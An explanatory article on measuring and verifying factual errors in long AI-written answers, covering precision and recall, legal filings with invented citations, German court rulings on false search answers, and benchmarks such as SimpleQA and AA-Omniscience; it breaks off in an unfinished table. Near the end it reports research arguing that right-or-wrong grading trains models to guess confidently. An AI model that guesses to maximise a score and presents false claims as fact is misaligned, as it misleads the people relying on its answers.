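# Hallucination benchmarks and the verification of long-form AI output in high-stakes use

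## What long-form factual errors are and why length matters

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people now use them to draft legal briefs, clinical notes and research reports, and to answer questions about the news. The text is usually fluent even when it is inaccurate. Some of it contains invented sources, wrong dates or false descriptions of real documents, errors that researchers call **hallucinations**.

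A one-word answer is right or wrong as a whole, but a page about a medicine may contain thirty separate statements, nearly all of them correct. A reader who acts on the page needs to know which statements, if any, are false. Researchers have built many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring method, to measure how often models make such errors. These benchmarks don't show whether a particular page is safe to use.

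### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

**Factuality** means that a statement agrees with real-world facts. **Faithfulness** means that it agrees with a document the user gave the model, such as a patient record to summarize. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness, but its faithfulness category also includes answers that ignore the user's instruction or contradict themselves.

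A statement can be true without being faithful to its source, and the reverse. In an experiment on how errors spread, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed the actor Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. If a user supplied an article with the altered date and asked for a summary, the sentence "Ford's date of birth is July 14, 1943" would be faithful but false. "Ford's date of birth is July 13, 1942" would be true but unfaithful, because nothing in the article supports it. Which failure matters more depends on the task. In a note of a medical visit, a correct general statement about the disease is still an error if the note attributes it to a patient who didn't say it.

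Researchers disagree about how much the word "hallucination" should cover. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reserves it for output that is inconsistent with the user's input (intrinsic hallucination) or with the model's training data (extrinsic hallucination). Under this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data makes a factual error but does not hallucinate. The paper separates hallucination from factual error because training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while access to outside documents adds knowledge. This distinction matters to developers but much less to patients, since an outdated dose does the same damage whether or not it appeared in the training data. Outsiders can also seldom inspect that data. A wider definition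 is more useful for judging finished texts: a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the evidence it should rest on.

### Claims, precision and recall

To score a long text, researchers usually break it into **atomic claims**, short statements that each carry one piece of information and that someone can check separately. Take this invented summary of a common diabetes drug:

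> Metformin treats type 2 diabetes. It reduces the amount of glucose that the liver releases. Common side effects are nausea and diarrhea. Patients can take it safely whatever the state of their kidneys.

The paragraph has four sentences but five atomic claims, because nausea and diarrhea count separately. The first four claims are true, but the last is false, since doctors do not give metformin to patients with severe kidney disease. **Factual precision**, the share of claims that the evidence supports, is 4/5, or 80%. A scorer who counted the two side effects as one claim would get 3/4, or 75%, so the score depends on how the claims are split.

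**Factual recall** is the share of required facts that an answer includes, and someone has to decide which facts are required. Suppose a pharmacist lists eight: the four true claims above, the warning about severe kidney disease, the rare risk of lactic acidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), possible vitamin B12 loss over years of use, and the advice that some patients should stop the drug before a scan with contrast dye. The summary includes four of the eight, so its recall is 50%.

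Deleting the false sentence would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%. Keeping only the first sentence would also give 100% precision, but recall would fall to 12.5%. Because a model can score well on precision by writing very little, some benchmarks report both measures. In Bang and colleagues' long-answer test of models from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Llama 3.3 70B (65% against 52%) but lower recall (59% against 75%). Neither measure accounts for how important a claim is, so the false sentence about kidneys lowers the summary's precision exactly as much as a mistake about nausea would.

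### The arithmetic of length

If each claim in an answer is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims has probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup> of containing no errors, and the expected number of errors is *n*(1 − *p*). At 98% accuracy, an answer with 30 claims has 0.6 errors on average and about a 55% chance (0.98<sup>30</sup>) of having none.

| Accuracy per claim | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
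|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 94% | 82% |

*Chance that an answer contains no error, if errors are independent.*

For a 30-claim answer to have a 95% chance of being error-free, each claim must be correct with probability *p* = 0.95<sup>1/30</sup>, or about 0.998. That is roughly one error in 585 claims.

Accuracy per claim also tends to fall as answers grow. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. Precision, the share of claims that were supported, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. On descriptions of things other than people, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. They attribute the decline mainly to "facts exhaustion", in which the model gives its most reliable facts first and has to add less reliable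 ones to fill a longer answer. In one experiment, the biographies had about 60 claims each after the opening sentence, with a precision of about 91%, or five or six unsupported claims per biography.

A model's individual claims can become more accurate while its responses contain errors almost as often, because the model may also write more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, compares GPT-5.5 with its predecessor on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

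The formula is only a guide, since real errors cluster. For a given average accuracy, clustering raises the share of error-free answers above *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, and the flawed answers contain several errors each. For example, 100 answers of 30 claims each at 98% precision contain 60 errors in total. If the errors fall independently, about 55 answers are clean. If they are packed into as few answers as possible, they fill two and leave 98 clean. If every error lands in a different answer, only 40 are clean. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of LLMs, also treats the formula as an aid to intuition, but holds that a cascade from one wrong assumption can push the true probability of an error-free answer below *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. That happens only if the cascade adds errors and so lowers the average accuracy.

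*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found that errors cluster in long answers. It tested 16 fairly small models on 600 Wikipedia topics, asking five questions per topic both separately and combined in one long query. In the combined answers, accuracy rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three mistakes in a row. Almost all the models were also less accurate when the questions were combined, so a score on isolated questions is a poor guide to accuracy in longer answers.

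Zhao and colleagues found a much weaker effect. In their biographies, an error made the next claim only slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1) and had no significant effect on later claims. When they planted a false fact in the opening sentence, precision fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence and did not fall in the remaining text as a whole.

The two results are probably compatible. Zhao and colleagues measured each claim against the average of its own answer, which removes differences in difficulty between subjects. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues pooled the most-viewed and least-viewed Wikipedia pages, so a run of correct facts is partly a sign that the model knows the topic. Errors may therefore cluster mostly because some subjects are hard, and less because one mistake leads to the next. Whatever the cause, clustering has the same effect on the share of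 answers without errors. If half of all 30-claim answers are perfectly accurate and the other half are 96% accurate per claim, the average is still 98%, but about 65% of answers contain no errors, compared with 55% if every answer were 98% accurate per claim.

Some critics have applied the same formula to tokens, the word fragments from which a model assembles its text, and concluded that long outputs must fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that a small number of key tokens carry most of the risk, so reliability depends much more on their number than on total length. Something similar seems plausible for claims, since including ten obscure facts would add much more risk than including ten well-known ones. Some of the evidence on this side is weak. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites the model DeepSeek-R1, which kept an accuracy above 10% on problems with 130 reasoning operations,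 where independent errors would supposedly have brought it close to zero. But independent errors at a rate of about 1.8% per operation would also leave accuracy at about 10%.

### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when one undetected error can harm someone's health, liberty, finances or rights. OpenAI's high-stakes test set, described in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), consists of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Subject matter is only a rough guide to the stakes, though, because a medical question can be trivial, while the answer to a travel question can affect whether someone overstays a visa.

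How much an error matters depends partly on the size of the possible loss and partly on whether the reader would notice the error. Huang and colleagues point out that models write convincingly enough to make hallucinations hard to detect. The people who most need a summary are also often those least able to correct it. A pharmacist would notice the error about metformin and kidneys, but a patient probably would not.

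As a rough rule, a check is worth making when it costs less than the chance of a serious error, times the chance that the check catches it, times the loss the error would cause. If there is a 2% chance of an error that would cost $50,000, a check that catches 80% of such errors is worth up to $800. If the error would cost only $20, the same check is worth up to 32 cents.

Software has made checking cheaper, but it still disagrees with human annotators on some claims. SAFE, an automatic method that searches Google for evidence on each claim, took Zhao and colleagues about 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer when its steps ran one after another. Their own method took seven minutes and cost about seven cents. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims, against 84% for SAFE. At 89% agreement, the software and the annotators would differ on about three claims in a 30-claim answer.

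### Measuring a model and verifying a text

A benchmark estimates how often a model errs over a set of prompts, while verification determines whether a particular text is correct. Discussions of AI reliability often confuse the two, typically by citing a low error rate as a reason to trust an answer.

A hallucination rate can be measured per claim or per response, and the two figures can differ widely. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts the hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 Thinking below 1% in five areas, including law and finance, when the model could browse the web. The news site Aigazine gives the card's overall values for the same model as 0.8% of claims incorrect and 5.8% of responses, or about one in seventeen, with at least one major error.

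Readers also cannot convert between claim-level and response-level error rates. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 made errors in 12.7% of claims and major errors in 22.0% of responses, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. Because the response figures leave out minor errors, readers cannot use them to work out how many responses were entirely correct or to test *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts responses with any error, but it measures them on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing mistakes. The company expects error rates on these cases to be much higher than in ordinary use.

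Even a perfectly measured error rate does not identify which documents contain errors. If a law firm produces 1,000 memos with a model that makes a major error in 5.8% of them, it should expect about 58 faulty memos. *Toward Epistemic Stability* makes the same point about machine learning in general, where a test score gives an expected error rate but no guarantee for any individual case. The firm can use the rate to choose a model and to decide how much checking to pay for. To find the faulty memos, a person or a tool has to compare each memo's claims with evidence.

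## Factual errors recorded in real use

The largest public record of hallucinations that got past a human reader comes from the courts. Lawyers and litigants cite earlier decisions, which anyone with access to a legal database can look up, so an invented citation is easier to prove than most factual errors.

### Court filings with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. The collection had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally lists a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, but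 it makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries concern invented cases, while others concern false quotations, outdated advice or a wrong account of what a real case decided.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported an earlier worldwide total of 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. The United States accounts for about two-thirds of the database. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted all US entries by year for the Maryland State Bar Association. Vaquill, a company that sells access to US legal texts, later used the database's download file to count the entries that involve a lawyer.

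| Year | All US entries (Langham, July 27, 2026) | US entries involving a lawyer (Vaquill, October 12, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 to date of count | 668 | 361 |

People who represent themselves in court account for most of the cases. Vaquill attributes 885 of 1,492 US entries (59%) to them and 587 (39%) to lawyers. A few entries concern expert witnesses or judges. The British barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK collection. Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025, and the collection reached 100 in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of them to unrepresented parties and 18% to lawyers, but warns that the figures do not establish which group makes more errors. Nobody knows how many filings either group drafts with AI. Case labels can also be wrong. When Stanford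 CIS, a law and technology center, selected 117 US lawyer cases from Charlotin's database in 2025, two turned out to involve self-represented people and a third was a duplicate.

Most entries end without a fine. Langham counts monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 US cases from 2025, most often between $1,000 and $5,000, and referrals to disciplinary authorities in 59. For 2026, up to late July, the figures were 58 fines and 21 referrals in 668 cases. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among US entries that involve lawyers and list a dollar amount, although some of these amounts are the other side's legal fees. At the top of the range, a federal judge in Oregon imposed about $110,000 in fines and fees on two lawyers in a case the judge called "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Courts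 seldom fine people who represent themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found at least 24 such fines in the US since mid-2023, and Charlotin told the outlet that invented citations were often only one of several reasons for the fines.

### A case in full: *Lnu v. Blanche*

*LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a disciplinary order from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, traces one set of errors from the first brief to the penalty. Three people had asked the court to review the refusal of their asylum claims. Their lawyer, Mike Sethi, signed an opening brief that cited two nonexistent decisions, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The brief also attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them. The government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in their answer.

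Both sides then asked the court to decide without a hearing, and the court refused. While preparing for the hearing, Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed that the two citations were wrong. Sethi told the court that the errors were typographical and asked to replace the citations with two real cases that had similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The judges read both cases and found that they did not support the points Sethi had cited the originals for.

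At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. A law graduate without a license had written the brief, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases in it. The judges also found four more invented cases in two other briefs by Sethi, one of which also cited "Eduardo v. Garland". Sethi and Rounds eventually accepted that AI was probably the source. The court fined each of them $2,500 and suspended both from practicing before it for six months, according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. The judges wrote that the penalty was severe mainly because of the false explanations, and that prompt disclosure might have made it lighter. The clients had already won their petition in November 2025.

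The order also describes how Sethi's reply brief cited a real decision, *Singh v. Gonzales*, for a rule about minor translation mistakes in asylum testimony, although that decision was about a motion filed too late. This is a **content failure**, in which the source exists but does not support the claim. An invented case is a **reference failure**, in which the cited source does not exist or the citation misidentifies it. The Ninth Circuit considers content failures potentially more dangerous to the legal profession because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. A search for the case name shows in seconds that "Eduardo v. Garland" is invented, but someone has to read *Singh* to discover that it does not support the rule.

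### Why the case count is not an error rate

A case enters Charlotin's database only if someone uses AI for a filing, the model invents something, nobody removes it, an opponent or judge notices, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. In *Lnu*, neither the lawyer who signed the brief nor the government's lawyers caught the invented cases. They were discovered because the court insisted on a hearing that neither side wanted. Nobody knows how many similar citations are in cases that judges decided without a hearing.

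The count also has no denominator. Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, tries to supply one in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. It divides the roughly 40 million US lawsuits filed since the start of 2023 by the 955 or so US cases then in the database, which gives one documented case per 41,000 lawsuits. Clio notes that the true number of cases is almost certainly higher because some false citations go unnoticed. The 40 million also include every lawsuit in which nobody used AI, so the ratio is weak evidence of how often an AI-drafted brief contains an invented case.

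More use can produce more recorded errors even if the tools improve. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings grew from 10,000 to 40,000 in a year while the share with an invented case fell from 2% to 1%, the number of faulty filings would double from 200 to 400.

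The same problem affects the recent decline. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November 23. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but part of the drop reflects delays in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23 but held only 117 fourth-quarter cases on the later date, so at least 33 of the new entries belonged to earlier quarters. The latest figures will probably rise as more decisions are found. Even if invented cases are really falling, content failures, which courts catch less often, could be rising.

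*A Typology of Typos* (2026), by Sobel, Liu and Park, tries to avoid the selection problem by searching millions of US legal filings from 2015 to 2025 for case citations that appeared invalid. Surprisingly, the search found no spike after chatbots arrived. One reason they give is that people also make citation errors, and these could hide the effect of AI. In a hypothetical set of a million citations, if typing errors made 0.5% look invalid, that would be 5,000 citations, and another 200 invented by AI would raise the rate only to 0.52%. The result makes a very large number of fake cases less likely, but there could still be thousands. The search also cannot detect real cases that lawyers cite for the wrong point.

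The database also cannot be used to rank products. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 US lawyer entries list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is named most often, which may only reflect how many people use it. Between 30 and 40 entries name a product made for lawyers.

### Consultancy reports and false search answers

Published reports have no opposing counsel to check them, so their errors come to light when a reader happens to check the references. In June 2026, Hale wrote in *A major KPMG report on AI...*, on the technology site TechRadar, that a report by the consultancy KPMG was full of hallucinations. Hale also passed on a warning about invented citations that came from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text.

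In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by Deloitte on the welfare system. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor with a book that did not exist. He caught the error because the title lay outside the professor's field, and a more plausible title might have gone unnoticed. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to nonexistent papers. In October, the department published a revised version disclosing that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. The Associated Press reported that the firm would refund part of its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars.

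False answers can also harm people who never used the product. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, October 2026) describes an interim injunction from the regional court in Aachen, Germany, over Google's AI Mode, a part of its search engine that writes full answers. A search for a doctor's name and the German word for a suspension from work returned text saying that the doctor had been suspended, had a criminal conviction and had been involved in several employment lawsuits. All of these details belonged to a different former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google replied that it would take no action. A formal warning from a lawyer also failed, and similar text appeared in later searches. The court then prohibited the false answers and held Google responsible as a *Störer*, a German legal category for someone who contributes to a violation without being its author.

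A Munich court had gone further in May, holding Google directly liable for a summary in its AI Overview and granting an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). According to the judgment (LG München I, 2026), the summary, which appears above ordinary search results, had linked a publishing company to "subscription traps", demands for payment from customers who had already paid, and frequent changes of name. The court reasoned that Google's system writes the summaries in its own words, that the text contained claims found in none of the sources, and that treating it like a list of search results would leave the people it harms without a remedy (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*). Each violation of the injunction can cost Google up to €250,000.

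Both rulings are interim, and neither settles the law even in Germany. They establish that particular answers were false, and the Aachen case also shows that a complaint to the provider did not stop them. The rulings cannot be used to estimate how many other people have similar text attached to their names, because victims must first find out about it, as the doctor did from a colleague.

### Tests of products as the public uses them

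Researchers can avoid the problem of uncaught errors by choosing the questions themselves and checking every answer. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact does this with chatbots. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. They then graded by hand the repeated answers of several chatbots to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria:

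- factuality, which includes whether the answer represents the evidence correctly;
- transparency about sources and uncertainty;
- timeliness, or whether the information is current;
- consistency over time and across different wordings of a question;
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. In the most consequential errors, some chatbots gave an old policy or figure as current, and several described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations, which could mislead someone about a benefit or a right. In a few cases, a model gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

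Daily repetition is the most useful part of this design. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on three days out of ten, a single day's test has a 70% chance of recording it as correct. But 22 questions about British public life are too few to give a general error rate, and the results depend heavily on which questions are asked. In an earlier trial, published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake images and false claims circulating online. The models made dozens of major errors, some of them after Full Fact had already published a correction.

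The broadest test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure includes answers whose only fault was poor sourcing, so it is not an error rate, though newspapers often quote it as one. Poor sourcing affected 31% of answers, and major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%. The questions were about current news, where a model's training data help least, and the products have changed since. The 20% is therefore a fair estimate for those assistants on news questions in mid-2025, but it is a poor guide to how accurately a chatbot of late 2026 would answer a question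 about history.

Varun Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known test in law in 2024 and published it in 2025 as *Hallucination-Free?*. They tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of legal documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, a range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also cites. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if its citation did not support it. They rejected the narrower definition that some vendors use, which covers only invented cases, because a tool could then score perfectly by answering every question with a link to the same famous decision. Common errors included misreading what a court had decided and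 presenting an argument the court had rejected as if it were the ruling.

In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit described these as the most recent independent data on such tools that it knew of, and added that the rates might have fallen since. Later work has looked at general chatbots instead. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. The researchers checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of court records. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than those early GPT-4o versions.

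ChatGPT's 6.57% is not comparable with the specialist tools' 17% or more, because the Princeton researchers counted citations while Magesh and colleagues counted answers, and a check against a case archive mostly finds reference failures. The 8,000 citations average about ten per draft. If one citation in fifteen is false and the errors are independent, about half of such drafts contain at least one false citation. The real share is probably lower because errors cluster, but GPT-5.1 may cite more cases than average, which would raise it, since the researchers found that newer models produce more citations per document.

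### Developers' figures from user traffic

OpenAI can see what people really ask ChatGPT and has published error rates on that basis. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used prompts representative of real conversations. An **LLM judge**, a language model that grades another model's output, searched the web and marked each answer's factual errors as minor or major. For the later GPT-5.2 Thinking, 5.8% of responses had a major error. At that rate, a million responses would include 58,000 with a major error, about 25 times the number of cases that Charlotin has found worldwide, which suggests that only a small part of the problem reaches a court.

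Such rates depend on the judge. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI had people assess claims independently, and they agreed with the judge on 75% of them. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the judge tended to find real errors that the people had missed. That is plausible, since a person with limited time may accept a claim that a search would refute, but OpenAI was assessing its own tool. Small biases also matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 0.8% of claims are false. A judge that catches them all but also flags 1% of correct claims would give an error rate of about 1.8%, while one that flags no correct claims but misses half the errors would give 0.4%.

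The user-reported conversations behind OpenAI's newer cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are good for comparing two models on difficult material, but like the court database, they come from errors that somebody noticed. A patient who believes a false statement about metformin and kidney disease has no reason to report it, so a model could improve on the reported conversations without making fewer of the errors that users are least able to recognize. Outside researchers cannot test for this because the conversations are private.

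## Tests that use short questions or a supplied document

Checking real conversations is slow because nobody knows the right answers in advance. Two kinds of test are faster because researchers decide what counts as correct before any model responds. They either write short questions with one known answer, or give the model a document and count anything the document does not support as an error. They can rerun the same test on new models.

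### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

*TruthfulQA*, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. One asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and the misconception is that they get arthritis. The best model of the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models often did worse, apparently because they had learned more misconceptions from the web. "I have no comment" counted as truthful, so a model could score 100% by declining to answer every question. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured whether the answers were informative.

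*SimpleQA*, which OpenAI published in 2024, asks about obscure facts. It has 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that should not change over time. It includes only questions that an OpenAI model had answered wrongly at least once. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly without access to outside sources.

In March 2025, OpenAI reported a SimpleQA score of 90% for a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Search raised the score this much because the question writers had to support each answer with a web page, and a second person had to find the same answer independently, so a search engine can usually find it too. OpenAI also estimated that about 3% of the reference answers were wrong or disputable, which leaves little room for improvement above 90%. With search on, SimpleQA now mostly measures whether a system can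 look up one fact. It still tests memory when search is off, and Google researchers have published *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned set of 1,000 of the questions, for that purpose.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a harder memory test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A software agent writes the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The agent rewrites or discards questions that are ambiguous or depend on the wording of a particular source. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The company also checks that the questions are difficult by trying them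 on models from many developers, so a model's error rate on them is much higher than it would be on the questions people ordinarily ask.

Models answer without web search or documents. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the answers into four groups. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of not knowing counts as not attempted.

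The company replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that most models had come to answer correctly, along with 600 that it had published. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

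If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined answers, the two main measures are:

> Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
>
> Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Removing easy questions can lower the net score without changing the hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly, and declines eight. Its net score is 68 and its hallucination rate is 60% (12 of the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly). If the testers drop 40 questions that it answered correctly, the net score falls to 47 (28/60, as a percentage), but the hallucination rate is still 60%.

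Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting has the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference between the two figures is the share of questions it answered incorrectly, about 12%. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.) The lowest hallucination rate on the page is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

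Out of 1,000 questions, the model gives about 790 correct answers and 120 incorrect ones, so about 13% of its definite answers are wrong, leaving out partially correct answers. A reader could easily misread the 57% as meaning that most of its answers are false. The 13% figure matters most to someone who has an answer in front of them, but the page does not list it.

Results from the first version show how far these measures can diverge. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the rate for Claude 4.1 Opus, and the paper by Jackson and colleagues gives the other 2025 rates.

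| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of definite answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% | 67 |

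*The "wrong" columns, the approximate net scores and the last hallucination rate follow from the published figures. "Definite answers" leaves out partially correct ones.*

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models from 2025 because it declined so many questions, but its definite answers were wrong more often than GPT-5's. A low hallucination rate means that a model tends to decline when it does not know the answer. This helps developers whose software can run a search whenever the model declines, but it doesn't mean that the answers the model does give are reliable. The third-lowest rate on the current page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

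Accuracy measures how often the model can supply a difficult fact from memory. The net score combines accuracy with errors, on the assumption that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good. In medicine or law, a wrong answer often does more harm than that. A hypothetical model with an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 4% would give 600 correct answers and 16 incorrect ones to 1,000 questions, for a net score of 58. Claude Fable 5.2 scores nine points higher, but the more cautious hypothetical model is the better choice if an error does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

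The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. If Fable correctly answered 30 of the questions it now declines and made no new errors, its rate would rise from 120/210 (57%) to 120/180 (67%). This affects the company's overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The 30 extra correct answers would add 0.3 points to the index through accuracy but subtract almost 0.5 through the hallucination rate.

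Scores on the test have still risen very quickly. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. A year later, the top score is 67, on a set that excludes the easiest questions.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

AA-Omniscience penalizes errors partly because of an argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. The paper opens with an example in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

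Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Anyone can use such a model to classify statements as true or false by accepting as true those to which it assigns a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. If the training text contains no pattern that separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier is wrong about half the time, so the model gets nearly all the birthdays it generates wrong.

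The theory also estimates a minimum hallucination rate for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors but fail to imitate the training text.

Later training could teach the model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues also argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an admission of ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way. If a model guesses on 100 questions with a 30% chance of being right on each, it earns about 30 points and makes about 70 false statements, while declining to answer would earn it nothing. Developers who train models to do well on these tests therefore also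 train them to guess.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A correct answer still earns one point, and declining earns zero. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is

> *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

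| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|
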